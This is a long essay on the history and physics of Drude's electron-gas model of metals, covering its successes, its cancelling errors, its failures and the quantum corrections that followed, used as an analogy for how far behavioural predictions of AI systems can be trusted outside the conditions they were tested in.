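# Drude's model of metals as a precedent for trusting predictions without a mechanism, and how far it applies to behavioural models of AI systems

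## Drude's model of metals and behavioural models of AI systems

Drude's model is a theory of how metals conduct electricity and heat. The German physicist Paul Drude published it in 1900, three years after J. J. Thomson discovered the electron and more than a decade before Ernest Rutherford proposed that atoms have a nucleus. Drude treated the particles that carry a current as a gas, flying through the metal until they hit something and fly off in a new direction. Students of solid-state physics still learn this theory first, and it still gives usable estimates of electrical conductivity, even though its description of what happens inside a metal is false.

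That history bears on a practical problem with AI systems (trained neural networks and the software around them). People who release or rely on such a system have to predict what it will do, but usually nobody can explain in any detail how its internals produce its behaviour. So they base their predictions on test scores, counts of past failures, or a general sense of what the system is like. Drude's model is a well-documented case of a wrong picture that gave some correct predictions. It also failed badly on heat capacity, thermopower (the voltage that a temperature difference produces) and the Hall effect (the sideways voltage that appears when a current crosses a magnetic field). Its value as a precedent depends on the details of the physics.

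### The electron gas

By 1900 James Clerk Maxwell and Ludwig Boltzmann had worked out the kinetic theory of gases, which derives the pressure and heat conduction of a gas from the motion and collisions of its molecules. In *Zur Elektronentheorie der Metalle* ("On the Electron Theory of Metals"), Drude applied that theory to charged particles moving freely in a metal. He allowed for several kinds of carrier, both positive and negative. Physicists now teach a version with only one kind, the electron. Toffoli (2026) gives its assumptions in their usual form in a university lecture, *The Drude Theory of Metals*.

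In Drude's model, an electron is unaffected between collisions by the other electrons or by the ions, which are the metal's atoms after they have given up their outer electrons. It moves in a straight line unless there is an external field, in which case its path follows from Newton's laws of motion. Collisions are instantaneous. In any short interval dt, an electron has a probability dt/τ of colliding, whatever its position or speed, where τ is the relaxation time, the average time between collisions. After a collision, the electron leaves in a random direction at a speed that depends only on the local temperature, regardless of how it was moving before.

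Taken literally, Drude's model looks hopeless. Pizzochero (2025) points out in *Two Wrongs Make One Right* that the electrons in a metal are about a thousand times as dense as the molecules of an ordinary gas. The electrical interactions that the model leaves out can have energies of several electronvolts, roughly a hundred times the kinetic energy of an electron in Drude's gas at room temperature.

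### The conductivity formula

Ohm's law relates the current density j (the current per unit of cross-sectional area) to the electric field E by j = σE. The constant σ is the material's conductivity, and its inverse is the resistivity ρ.

To get σ from Drude's model, start with one electron of charge −e and mass m. The field pulls on it with a force −eE. If it last collided a time t ago and left that collision with velocity v₀, its velocity now is

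v = v₀ − eEt/m

Next, average over all the electrons in the wire. The v₀ terms cancel, because collisions send electrons off in every direction equally. The average of t is τ. What remains is a slow drift, −eEτ/m, on top of the random motion. With n electrons per unit volume, the current density is −ne times the drift velocity, which gives

j = (ne²τ/m)E, and so σ = ne²τ/m

The average of t, the time since an electron's last collision, is exactly τ, the average gap between collisions. It would be τ/2 if the gaps were all equal, but they are irregular, and a random moment is more likely to fall in a long gap than in a short one. *Drude's lesser known error of a factor of two and Lorentz's correction* (Singh, 2024) derives the average from the chance that an electron has gone a time t without a collision, which is e^(−t/τ). Drude used τ/2, so his formula for electrical conductivity gives half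 the modern value. This error happened to bring his most celebrated result, a nearly right ratio of heat to electrical conduction, closer to the measurements.

Copper shows the sizes involved. Each atom contributes one free electron, and Lee, in *Drude's model*, a lecture course from Seoul, lists the resulting density as 8.47 × 10²² per cubic centimetre, or about 8.5 × 10²⁸ per cubic metre. The resistivity of copper at room temperature is about 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ Ωm. Turning the formula round,

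τ = m/(ρne²) = (9.11 × 10⁻³¹) / (1.7 × 10⁻⁸ × 8.5 × 10²⁸ × (1.60 × 10⁻¹⁹)²) ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ s

The average time between collisions is 25 femtoseconds, the same value that *Drude theory and the free electron model*, lecture notes from Delft, gives for copper at 300 K. In a field of one volt per metre, the electrons then drift at about 4 millimetres per second, while their random speed in Drude's model is about 120 kilometres per second.

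### What τ stands for

This calculation does not predict the resistivity of copper. The charge and mass of the electron come from other experiments, and n comes from counting atoms, but τ is chosen to make the formula match the measured resistivity. A τ of 25 femtoseconds gives 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ Ωm because it was calculated from that value.

Even as a fit, it leaves n and τ partly undetermined, since the resistance fixes only their product. In a 1911 letter to Hendrik Lorentz, which Sauer quotes in *Einstein and the Early Theory of Superconductivity, 1919–1922*, Albert Einstein complained that when a metal's conductivity changed with temperature, one could not tell whether the number of electrons had changed, or the length of their free paths, or both.

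Predicting τ requires a mechanism, meaning an account of the parts and processes that produce a behaviour, good enough to predict what would happen if one of them changed. Here that means knowing what the electrons hit, how far apart those obstacles are and how fast the electrons travel between them. In the standard account of Drude's model, the obstacles are the ions. *The Drude Model*, a 2024 article published by the Brazilian Physical Society, applies this to copper. It sets the distance between collisions equal to the distance between atoms, 2.28 × 10⁻¹⁰ m, and divides by the thermal speed to get a τ of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ s. With this mechanism, the formula gives a conductivity of 4.6 × 10⁶ per ohm-metre, about thirteen times lower than the measured 5.9 × 10⁷. The article calls this "only an order of magnitude off", which is fair for 1900, when several of the inputs were uncertain.

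Electrons in a metal can pass many ions without hitting one, but the free path calculated from their classical speed once suggested otherwise. As Lee describes, multiplying that speed by fitted values of τ between 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻¹⁴ s gives a free path of 1 to 10 ångström, about the spacing of atoms, so it was natural to conclude that electrons bump into ions. But the classical speed is about ten times too low, and Toffoli notes that the free path can reach a centimetre in cold, nearly flawless samples. An electron travelling that far passes tens of millions of ions without hitting one.

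It is less clear than the textbooks suggest that Drude believed electrons collide mainly with ions. When he derives the heat conductivity, he quotes Boltzmann's formula for the free path of particles that collide with one another, but doesn't use it because the metal's atoms may also influence the motion. He instead treats the free path as a function of temperature whose value he cannot determine in advance. In a later passage, on the heat that a current produces, the carriers lose their surplus energy in collisions with other carriers. The 1900 paper therefore left the free path unexplained, as later versions of the model could leave the relaxation time, and collisions with ions became the standard explanation. That explanation was wrong, because electrons scatter from departures from a perfectly regular lattice, such as vibrations and impurities.

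Why did the mistake not ruin the conductivity formula? A second derivation makes the reason plain. During a short interval dt, a fraction dt/τ of the electrons collide and lose, on average, all their momentum. The rest keep theirs and gain F dt from whatever force F acts on them. For the average momentum p this gives

dp/dt = −p/τ + F

Collisions appear in this equation only as a drag of strength 1/τ. The equation does not include the size, charge or position of the obstacles, so a physicist can replace ions with vibrations without changing it. *Transport*, a set of lecture notes from Pisa, therefore treats the origin of scattering as a problem with the meaning of a parameter rather than a true failure of Drude's model.

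τ does have some content, though. It is a single number for all the electrons, the same at every speed and every field strength, and that assumption has consequences which a resistance measurement does not already contain. If the field oscillates with angular frequency ω, the drag equation gives a conductivity of σ₀/(1 − iωτ), where σ₀ is the value for a steady field. For ordinary metals the response should therefore start to change in the far infrared. Once somebody has fitted τ to the resistance, this is a real prediction, and it could have failed.

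Drude's model combines a wrong mechanism with a fitted placeholder, τ, so it is not an example of successful prediction without any mechanism. It described the electrons in a metal as a gas with classical speeds and a classical heat capacity. Some of Drude's results relied directly on that description, while the conductivity formula needs only τ.

### Behavioural models of AI systems

A behavioural model of an AI system is a rule, curve or description that predicts the system's outputs or scores from its past behaviour or outward features, without an account of its internals.

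Some behavioural models are curves fitted to scores. A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates an AI system's performance to its size, its training data or the computation used to train it. Developers use scaling laws to estimate how well a larger system will perform before they pay for it. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that it can complete with a 50% success rate. Forecasters fit a trend line to time horizons plotted against release dates and extend it to systems that do not exist yet. The slope of such a line has much the same status as τ in Drude's model, because forecasters estimate it from the data and in practice do not derive it from the workings of the network.

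Other behavioural models estimate how often something happens. A tester runs a system a thousand times on some kind of request, counts the harmful answers, and expects about the same share next month. Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, automated a version of this for AI systems that reason at length in writing before they answer. They ran each question ten times to find how often an answer recurred, then trained a second network to estimate that frequency from a single run. It beat GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which were given the same reasoning as ordinary text, at less than a ten-thousandth of their estimated computing cost. Levy and colleagues present the method as a way to forecast a system's behaviour without explaining how the system works. The method is not quite purely behavioural, because the forecasting network starts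 as a copy of the target system's own weights and does worse without them, but nobody has to state what those weights compute.

The last kind is a description of dispositions, such as "it acts like a helpful assistant". It contains no numbers or curves, but it may be what most users rely on. Users who accept this description expect the system to attempt reasonable requests, admit a mistake when shown one, and not delete files out of spite. They infer this from what they know of helpful people.

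Some of these behavioural models are more like Drude's than others. A trend line for scores makes no claim about how the system works inside, and it has less structure than Drude's formula, which rests on Newton's second law and independently measured quantities. Describing an AI system as a helpful assistant is more like describing the electrons in a metal as a gas. The description borrows from a familiar domain, and it could be wrong about the inside of the system even if most of the predictions people draw from it come true.

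### Regime and extrapolation

The regime of a behavioural model, or of Drude's model, is the range of conditions in which people have fitted and checked it, and using the model outside that range is extrapolation.

A driver who has spent the summer with a car knows fairly exactly how far it takes to stop from 50 kilometres per hour on warm, mostly dry roads. On the first icy morning of winter, the same driver relies on that knowledge and slides into the car in front. More summer stops would not have helped, but knowing that a car stops by friction between tyre and road, and that ice removes most of that friction, would have. A new coat of paint also takes the car outside the summer's conditions, strictly speaking, yet the car stops exactly as before. Extrapolation is therefore sometimes harmless, but the driver cannot tell when from the record of past stops alone.

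The value of 25 femtoseconds for copper also applies only at room temperature. When the Leiden laboratory cooled mercury to about 4 K in 1911, the metal's resistance suddenly fell almost to zero, and Sauer observes that the theories of the time gave no definite prediction for such temperatures. The limits of a behavioural model of an AI system can lie much closer to the conditions it was fitted to. Levy and colleagues trained forecasters that transferred to new variants of a familiar set of problems without further training, but they trained them for up to 600 more steps for an unfamiliar set.

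Within its regime, a behavioural model can be checked against what the AI system does. The open question is how far to trust its predictions outside that regime when nobody knows the mechanism. One view is that a model that has passed enough varied tests can be trusted on new cases even if the mechanism is unknown. A second view is that trust beyond the tested range requires a mechanism, because without one we can't tell which changes will affect the system's behaviour. A third view is that neither rule holds for a behavioural model as a whole, and that each prediction must be judged by what it depends on. In Drude's model, for example, the conductivity σ depends on the average time between collisions, τ, but not on what the electrons hit.

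## How Drude's model got the ratio of heat to electrical conduction nearly right

Fitting τ to the resistivity of copper is a weak test of Drude's model. The ratio of a metal's thermal conductivity to its electrical conductivity is a stronger test because τ cancels out, leaving nothing to adjust. Sauer calls Drude's explanation of this ratio the most impressive success of the electron theory of metals, although the explanation uses badly wrong values for the electrons' heat capacity and speed.

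### The Wiedemann-Franz law

Metals that conduct electricity well also conduct heat well. Silver, for example, does both roughly twelve times as well as lead. In 1853 the German physicists Gustav Wiedemann and Rudolph Franz reported that the thermal conductivity κ (the heat flow per unit area for a given temperature gradient), divided by the electrical conductivity σ, comes to about the same value for different metals at the same temperature. In 1872 the Danish physicist Ludvig Lorenz, a different man from Hendrik Lorentz, added that this value rises in proportion to the absolute temperature T. Together the two findings make up what physicists now call the Wiedemann-Franz law:

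κ/(σT) = L

The constant L is the Lorenz number, and it is about 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ WΩ/K².

The law is only approximate. Among the metals that Pizzochero plots at 273 K, L ranges from 2.12 × 10⁻⁸ for sodium to 2.90 × 10⁻⁸ for niobium, and lecture slides from Kiel University list 3.04 × 10⁻⁸ for tungsten. L also changes a little with temperature. Lorentz's 1924 conference report, *Application de la théorie des électrons aux propriétés des métaux* (1927), cites measurements by Jaeger and Diesselhorst between 18 °C and 100 °C. As the absolute temperature rose by a factor of 1.28, κ/σ rose by a factor of only 1.12 to 1.25, depending on the metal. Even so, L differs by less than 50% between metals whose conductivities differ more than tenfold.

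### Deriving the ratio

Drude assumed that electrons carry all the heat through a metal and that the atoms, which only vibrate about fixed positions, carry none. This is nearly true of ordinary metals.

Picture a metal bar that is hotter at its left end, and an imaginary plane across the middle. Half the electrons near the plane are moving right. On average they last collided a time τ ago, at a distance v_xτ to the left, where v_x is their speed along the bar. In Drude's model a collision resets an electron's energy to suit the local temperature, so these electrons carry the energy E of a slightly hotter place. The electrons moving left carry the energy of a slightly cooler place. Equal numbers cross in each direction, so no net charge flows, but energy does. Per unit area and time, the flow is

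½nv_x[E(x − v_xτ) − E(x + v_xτ)] ≈ −nv_x²τ(dE/dT)(dT/dx)

The quantity n(dE/dT) is the electrons' heat capacity per unit volume, c. The electrons move equally in all three dimensions, so the average of v_x² is one third of v², the average squared speed. The thermal conductivity is therefore

κ = ⅓v²τc

This is the derivation that Singh gives. Dividing by the electrical conductivity, σ = ne²τ/m, leaves

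κ/σ = mv²c/(3ne²)

and τ has gone. Electrons that collide less often carry both heat and charge more easily, and by the same factor, so nobody needs to know how often they collide.

Now v² and c need values, and Drude took them from the theory of gases. In a gas the average kinetic energy of a particle is ½mv² = (3/2)k_BT, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant, so mv² = 3k_BT. Each particle contributes (3/2)k_B to the heat capacity, so c = (3/2)nk_B. Putting both in,

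κ/σ = (3k_BT)(3/2)(nk_B)/(3ne²) = (3/2)(k_B/e)²T

L = (3/2)(k_B/e)² = 1.11 × 10⁻⁸ WΩ/K²

The number of electrons and their mass also cancel, leaving only k_B and e. These are the same in every metal and at every temperature, so Drude's model explains both what Wiedemann and Franz found and what Lorenz added. Steven Simon remarks, in a textbook that Pizzochero quotes, that before Drude nobody had any idea why the ratio should be constant.

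τ cancels only if the same τ applies to heat and to charge, so the ratio can depend on what the electrons hit. Lorentz (1905), in *The motion of electrons in metallic bodies I*, pointed out that he and Drude could conclude that the ratio is universal only because they had neglected collisions between electrons. Such collisions would reduce the flow of heat but not the electric current, because in a current all the electrons drift the same way.

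Drude also had to assume that every free carrier has exactly one elementary charge, positive or negative. He allowed for particles with two or more, but his ratio would not be universal if they were among the free carriers. A doubly charged carrier would contribute four times as much to the electrical conductivity for the same contribution to the heat flow, which would lower the ratio.

### Drude's factor of two

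Drude's published formula amounts to L = 3(k_B/e)², which gives 2.23 × 10⁻⁸, not 1.11 × 10⁻⁸. The published value is twice as large and much closer to the measurements. For silver at 18 °C, the figures Lorentz reports correspond to a measured L of 2.36 × 10⁻⁸, about 6% above Drude's value. For copper at 0 °C, the table from Kiel University gives 2.23 × 10⁻⁸, which matches Drude's value to three digits.

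The ratio comes out double because Drude's electrical conductivity contains τ/2, while his thermal conductivity contains τ. He took the thermal formula from the theory of gases, and it uses the whole distance between collisions.

The τ/2 would not have distorted the ratio if Drude had also used it for the electrons carrying heat across the plane. Singh shows that using either way of averaging for both conductivities gives (3/2)(k_B/e)². He found the same mistake in one of his own books and in A. H. Wilson's textbook *The Theory of Metals*.

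Drude gave all the carriers of one kind the same speed, whereas Maxwell's theory has a spread of speeds. He warned readers in his introduction that the numerical factors could still be calculated more exactly.

In 1905 Lorentz gave the electrons Maxwell's distribution of speeds and treated the atoms as fixed, rigid spheres. In this model electrons travel the same average distance between collisions whatever their speed, so fast electrons collide more often than slow ones and no single relaxation time applies to them all. Lorentz also included an effect that Drude had left out of this calculation. In an unevenly heated bar, electrons drift until charge builds up at the ends and stops the drift.

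Comparing the formulas in Lorentz's paper with Drude's, his electrical conductivity is 1.84 times as large and his thermal conductivity 1.23 times as large. The ratio therefore falls to two thirds of Drude's, and

L = 2(k_B/e)² = 1.49 × 10⁻⁸ WΩ/K²

Singh credits Lorentz with removing the factor of two by using a single relaxation time, which would suggest a coefficient of 3/2. In his own paper, however, Lorentz assumed a fixed free path and got a coefficient of 2. His more careful classical answer is therefore somewhat closer to the measured value than the simple one of 1.11 × 10⁻⁸, but clearly further from it than the one Drude published.

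### Sommerfeld's correction

Deriving the correct value required quantum mechanics. In 1925 Wolfgang Pauli proposed the exclusion principle, under which no two electrons can occupy the same quantum state, so each energy level of a freely moving electron in a metal can hold only two electrons, with opposite spins. Two or three years later Arnold Sommerfeld rebuilt Drude's electron gas model on that principle.

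Electrons that cannot share states have to stack up. The first two take the lowest level, the next two the level above, and so on until all of them have a place. The energy of the highest level they fill at absolute zero is the Fermi energy, ε_F. It depends only on how densely the electrons are packed:

ε_F = (ħ²/2m)(3π²n)^(2/3)

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. For copper, with the electron density that Lee lists, this gives 7.0 electronvolts. The typical thermal energy k_BT at 300 K is 0.0259 electronvolts, which is 271 times smaller. Copper at room temperature is therefore a very cold electron gas, by its own standards, and the classical formulas apply only to a hot one.

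This changes the heat capacity first. An electron deep in the stack cannot take up a little heat, because other electrons already occupy the states just above it. Only electrons within about k_BT of the top can move up. Sommerfeld's heat capacity is

c = (π²/2)(k_BT/ε_F)nk_B

In copper at 300 K that is 0.018k_B per electron, where Drude's model has 1.5k_B. Drude's value is 82 times too large.

The speed also changes, because the electrons that carry heat and current have energies near the Fermi energy, ε_F. They move at v_F = √(2ε_F/m), which for copper is about 1,570 kilometres per second, compared with 117 in Drude's model. The formula for κ uses the square of the speed, and Drude's v² is 181 times too small.

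Nothing else in the derivation has to change. With Sommerfeld's values in place of Drude's,

L = (1/3)(2ε_F)(π²/2)(k_BT/ε_F)(k_B/e²T) = (π²/3)(k_B/e)² = 2.44 × 10⁻⁸ WΩ/K²

The Fermi energy cancels, so the result is again the same for every metal. Allen and Butler note in *Electrical conduction in metals* (1978) that it exceeds Drude's published value by a factor of only (π/3)², or about 10%.

### Two errors that cancel

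L depends on the product of v² and c. For copper, Drude's model makes v² 181 times too small and c 82 times too large, so L is too small by a factor of 181/82, or 2.2. Both errors are proportional to ε_F/k_BT, so their ratio, and therefore the error in L, is the same for any metal and temperature at which the electron gas is cold in Sommerfeld's sense.

Drude's model also gets the temperature dependence of both quantities wrong. In his model v² rises in proportion to T and the heat capacity is constant, whereas in Sommerfeld's theory the heat capacity rises in proportion to T and the speed is constant. Lorenz's addition to the law requires only that the product be proportional to T, which is true in both.

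Pizzochero asks what would happen to the prediction if Drude's model contained only one of the two errors. Suppose that a physicist in 1910 had somehow learned the true heat capacity of the electrons in copper, and put it into Drude's formula while leaving the speed alone. The new version would have been closer to the truth than the old one, but its value for L would have been about 180 times too small. With the true speed and the old heat capacity, L would have been about 80 times too large. These are the four combinations for copper at 300 K:

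| Squared speed | Heat capacity | L (WΩ/K²) | κ/σ as temperature rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drude's | Drude's | 1.11 × 10⁻⁸ | proportional to T |
| Drude's | Sommerfeld's | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | proportional to T² |
| Sommerfeld's | Drude's | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ | constant |
| Sommerfeld's | Sommerfeld's | 2.44 × 10⁻⁸ | proportional to T |

The half-corrected versions also get the temperature dependence wrong. Between 18 °C and 100 °C, κ/σ rises by a factor of 1.64 if only the heat capacity is corrected, and stays constant if only the speed is corrected. Jaeger and Diesselhorst measured increases by factors of 1.12 to 1.25. The physicist of 1910 would therefore have had good reason to abandon the correct heat capacity. Pizzochero takes the example to show that bringing a theory closer to the truth can make its predictions worse.

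### How good the prediction was

Without the factor of two, Drude's model puts L below the measured value for every metal mentioned above, by a factor of 1.9 for sodium and 2.7 for tungsten. That is still a respectable result for a theory with no adjustable constant. By comparison, the estimate of copper's conductivity from collisions with ions was about thirteen times too low.

Pizzochero counts Drude's result as a genuine prediction because Drude used no measured conductivity, thermal or electrical, in building his theory. It was not a forecast in the ordinary sense, since the law was 47 years old and Drude knew what he was trying to explain. Calling it a prediction still seems fair for the constancy of the ratio, which is the more successful part of the result. The ratio is constant because the same particles, with the same collisions, carry both heat and charge in the model, and because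 the product of v² and c is proportional to nT.

Drude's theory deserves less credit for the numerical value. Once τ, n and m cancel, L is (k_B/e)², which is 7.4 × 10⁻⁹, times a multiplier that depends on the rest of the theory. Drude's published multiplier was 3, the consistent version of his argument gives 3/2, Lorentz got 2, and Sommerfeld's is 3.29. *Lorenz Number and Electronic Thermoelectric Figure of Merit*, a 2020 paper, calculates L for free electron gases with a wide range of Fermi energies and finds that it always lies between 1.11 and 2.44 × 10⁻⁸. By that calculation, any consistent free-electron theory would have come within a factor of 2.2 of Sommerfeld's value, which is one reason to doubt that Drude's success was pure luck.

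Physicists at the time could not easily judge how accurate the number was, because calculating L required k_B and e. Allen and Butler observe that accurate values of these constants became available only with Max Planck's work of October 1900. To estimate k_B, Drude started from the number of molecules in a cubic centimetre of gas, and the estimates he quoted for that number differed by a factor of a hundred.

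This problem could be avoided because L depends only on the ratio k_B/e. The pressure of a gas gives the thermal energy of a known mass of hydrogen, electrolysis gives the charge that the same mass carries as ions, and the unknown number of atoms cancels when one is divided by the other. In 1905 Lorentz used this method to calculate the average thermal energy of an electron at 18 °C, and got 0.038 electronvolts in modern units. He then calculated the same energy from the measured conductivities of silver, using his own formula for their ratio, and got 0.047. He thought the agreement "not quite satisfactory" but close enough to give confidence that Drude's theory "rests on a sound basis". He added in a footnote that Drude's formula agreed better; it gives 0.039 from the same silver data.

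The constancy of the ratio was also in some doubt. In *The motion of electrons in metallic bodies II*, Lorentz (1905) wrote that "rather large deviations" from a common value had led Drude to assume more than one kind of free electron. A theory with several kinds of carrier can more easily fit metals that deviate from that value, so its agreement with the law is a weaker test of it.

Lorentz had kept Drude's physical picture and improved the mathematics, but his prediction fit the measurements less well. Looking back in 1924, he said that his own formula agreed with the measurements for silver much less satisfactorily than Drude's did. In hindsight, this was a sign that the close match of 1900 was partly due to a mistake. But Lorentz could not have learned from the ratio that the heat capacity and the speed were wrong, because any pair of values with the right product fits it equally well.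 Physicists had to look at a quantity that depends on only one of them to find the error.

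## What Drude's model got wrong, and what electrons scatter from

Heat capacity is such a quantity, because it does not depend separately on the speed of the electrons. Physicists had measured it for most metals long before 1900, and those measurements were the first to conflict with Drude's model.

### Heat capacity and thermopower

Under the classical rule of equipartition, each independent way a particle can move or store energy holds ½k_BT on average at temperature T. An atom in a solid can vibrate in three directions, with both kinetic and potential energy in each, so it should contribute 3k_B to the heat capacity. Pierre Dulong and Alexis Petit found roughly this value for solid elements in 1819, and metals and insulators both come close to it.

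A free electron has only kinetic energy, so by the same rule it adds (3/2)k_B. Copper, with one free electron per atom, should then have a heat capacity of 4.5k_B per atom, and aluminium, with three, should have 7.5k_B. At room temperature both metals have about 2.9k_B, so the electrons take up very little heat. Physicists can measure the electrons' share at low temperatures, where the vibrations of the atoms die away. Scaled up to 300 K, the result for copper is 0.025k_B per electron, less than 2% of Drude's value.

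The same error spoils the thermopower. When one end of a bar is hotter, electrons arriving from that end move faster than those arriving from the other, so on average the electrons drift towards the cold end at a speed proportional to τ. Charge builds up until an electric field drives them back equally fast, and that return drift is also proportional to τ. Once τ cancels, the field per degree of temperature difference is

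Q = −c/(3ne)

where c is again the electrons' heat capacity per unit volume. With Drude's c this is −k_B/2e, or −43 microvolts per kelvin, in every metal. *The Drude Model* derives a field of the same size. The measured values for most common metals are a few microvolts per kelvin, and copper's is about +1.8, which is 24 times smaller and has the opposite sign. The Lorenz number depends on the product of v² and c, so Drude's low speed could make up for his high heat capacity. In the formula for thermopower c stands alone.

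The German physicist Max Reinganum pointed out the problem with heat capacity in 1900, the year Drude's theory appeared. He wrote that if metals contain about as many free electrons as atoms, the accepted explanation of Dulong and Petit's law "would have to be replaced by a completely different theory" (translated in Renn, 1997, *Einstein's Controversy with Drude and the Origin of Statistical Mechanics*).

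Reinganum otherwise supported Drude. According to *Foundations of Statistical Physics*, an editorial note in Einstein's collected papers, he showed that Drude's main results need only equipartition, and no assumption about how the charge carriers interact with the atoms. In the same paper, which appeared by the end of 1900, he also found evidence against equipartition.

According to Renn, equipartition already had a well-known problem, because many gases had smaller heat capacities than it implied, given how complicated chemists knew their molecules to be. Drude had justified applying it to electrons in a metal by citing a paper by Boltzmann on gas molecules. In 1901 Einstein sent Drude two objections in a now-lost letter. Renn argues from the surrounding correspondence that one concerned this justification and the other was probably about heat capacity. The second is a conjecture, but a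 plausible one, since Einstein dropped his own electron theory of metals shortly after reading Reinganum. Drude cited Reinganum in 1902 but did not answer the point about heat capacity.

Reinganum's proviso allowed Drude's model to be reconciled with measured heat capacities. If only one atom in a hundred gave up an electron, the electrons would add just 0.015k_B per atom to the heat capacity, too little to notice. The Lorenz number would stay the same, because the electron density n cancels from it. But the time between collisions, τ, would have to be a hundred times longer to give copper its conductivity, and at the classical speed an electron would then travel about 290 nanometres between collisions, past more than a thousand atoms. Having fewer electrons also wouldn't correct the predicted thermopower, because n cancels from that too. By 1911 physicists broadly agreed that either the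 predicted heat capacity was wrong or the electrons' share of it was negligible.

### Metals in a magnetic field

The Hall effect gives a separate count of the electrons. Suppose a current flows along a metal strip while a magnetic field B passes through the strip's face. The magnetic force on an electron drifting at speed v is evB, and it pushes the electron towards one edge. Electrons collect there until their electric field pushes back just as hard, which happens when the sideways field reaches vB. Since the current density is j = nev, this field equals jB/ne. The Hall coefficient is the sideways field divided by jB, with a sign that shows the charge of the carriers:

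R_H = −1/ne

For copper this gives −7.4 × 10⁻¹¹ m³/C. The measured value is about −5.5 × 10⁻¹¹, which implies 1.3 free electrons per atom. That is hard to reconcile with one electron for every hundred atoms.

Drude's model does worse for zinc. Assuming two free electrons per atom, it predicts a Hall coefficient of −4.7 × 10⁻¹¹, but the measured value is about +3.3 × 10⁻¹¹. The predicted size is reasonable, but the measured sign is the opposite, as if positive particles carried the current.

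Physicists already knew this in 1900. Edwin Hall had discovered the effect in 1879, when there was hardly any question of a theory of electrons (Lorentz 1906), and experimenters had since found that its direction differs from metal to metal. Drude's original theory allowed for positive carriers as well as negative ones. Lorentz explained that the two kinds produce Hall effects of opposite sign, and the larger effect determines the overall sign. The original theory could therefore accommodate zinc, and only the version with electrons alone gets the sign wrong. But the original theory predicted much less than that version, because the number and mobility of the positive carriers could be chosen to suit each metal. Richard Gans compared Drude's theory with Hall measurements in 1906 and found poor agreement, above all in the sign. In 1911 Karl Baedeker judged the theory inaccurate for the whole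 family of such magnetic effects.

The version with electrons alone also wrongly predicts no magnetoresistance, the change in a metal's resistance when it is placed in a magnetic field. Once the sideways electric force balances the magnetic force, the electrons drift along the strip as though neither existed, so TU Delft's *Solutions for Drude model exercises* gives a resistivity that does not depend on the magnetic field, B. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, had found in the 1850s that a magnetic field changes the resistance of iron. The resistance of bismuth rises by roughly half in a field of one tesla, and laboratories in the 1890s used spirals of bismuth wire to measure magnetic fields.

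The last magnetic failure was discovered later. Copper, gold and bismuth are diamagnetic, meaning that a magnet weakly repels them. Copper's susceptibility, which measures the strength of its response, is about −1 × 10⁻⁵. In his doctoral thesis of 1911, Niels Bohr showed that a classical gas of electrons can't produce this effect, because its total magnetisation in equilibrium is exactly zero. A magnetic force always acts at right angles to an electron's motion, so it never changes the electron's energy, and in classical physics the equilibrium distribution of electrons depends only on their energies. Each electron circling inside the metal forms a small loop of current that opposes the field, but electrons bouncing along the surface carry a current in the opposite direction, which cancels the effect of the loops.

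### The search for the obstacles

None of the formulas above contains τ, so discovering what electrons hit could not have corrected them. Yet the obvious gap in the theory was that it didn't establish what the electrons hit, and the ions were the obvious candidate. *Propagation in a Crystal Lattice*, in The Feynman Lectures on Physics, explains why. The atoms in a crystal are only a few ångström apart, and each is about one ångström across to a passing electron, so one would expect an electron to hit one almost immediately.

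Copper's resistance implies that electrons collide much less often than they would if they hit every ion in their path. A textbook supplement from Macmillan Learning treats copper ions as spheres with a radius r of 0.1 nanometres. An electron would then travel an average of 1/(nπr²), or 0.38 nanometres, between collisions, where n is the number of ions per unit volume. That would take 3.5 femtoseconds at the classical speed, but copper's resistance implies 25 femtoseconds between collisions. An electron moving at 117 kilometres per second covers 2.9 nanometres in that time and passes about eleven atoms, since neighbouring atoms in copper are 0.26 nanometres apart.

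The result for lead looked more encouraging. The same calculation gives a free path of about 0.15 nanometres, less than the distance between lead atoms. Some metals came out above the atomic spacing and others below it, and the number of electrons was uncertain, so a physicist of the time could reasonably call this agreement in order of magnitude.

The model's error about temperature was harder to explain away. If fixed ions stop the electrons, the free path is the same at every temperature, and τ shrinks only because the electrons speed up in proportion to √T. Resistivity should then also rise in proportion to √T, or by 17% between 0 °C and 100 °C. In copper it rises by about 43%. *The Drude Model* notes that Heinrich Lenz's measurements of 1838 already showed resistance rising roughly in proportion to temperature, and slightly faster in the upper part of the range.

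An electron's free path grows as the metal cools. In the early 1890s James Dewar and John Ambrose Fleming used liquefied gases to measure resistances down to about −200 °C. At 77 K, near the bottom of that range, copper's resistivity is more than eight times lower than at room temperature. Even at the classical speed, which also falls with temperature, an electron would travel about 12 nanometres between collisions, passing nearly fifty atoms that are still in its path.

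Sommerfeld's theory made it harder to explain how electrons travel so far between collisions. At the Fermi speed of 1,570 kilometres per second, an electron in room-temperature copper travels 39 nanometres in the 25 femtoseconds between collisions, or 150 times the distance between atoms. Felix Bloch took up the question in Leipzig as a graduate student of Werner Heisenberg. Odeh (2018), in *About the Quantum Mechanics of the Electrons in Crystal Lattices*, quotes Bloch's later account of the problem of how electrons could "sneak by all the ions" without hitting one every few ångström.

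Bloch's answer, published in 1928, depends on the electron being a wave. Every ion that a wave meets sends out a small wavelet. If the ions are scattered at random, the wavelets go off in all directions and the original wave loses strength. In a perfectly regular lattice, they combine into a wave that keeps going. Bloch proved that the possible states of an electron in such a lattice have the form

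ψ(r) = e^(ik·r) u(r)

The first factor is the wave of a free electron, with a vector k that gives its direction and wavelength. The second factor, u, repeats from one cell of the crystal to the next, so it alters the wave in the same way near each ion. An electron in one of these states keeps a steady average velocity indefinitely. Similarly, light passes through clear ice but scatters from cracks and bubbles.

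A perfect lattice at rest would therefore have no resistance. Resistance comes from whatever breaks the regularity, chiefly foreign atoms, defects and the thermal vibrations of the ions. It rises with temperature because the ions vibrate more. Well above the lowest temperatures, their mean square displacement grows in proportion to T, and so does the rate at which they scatter electrons. Impurities scatter electrons about equally at every temperature. This explains a rule that Augustus Matthiessen found in the 1860s, that the resistivity of an impure metal is roughly that of the pure metal plus a constant.

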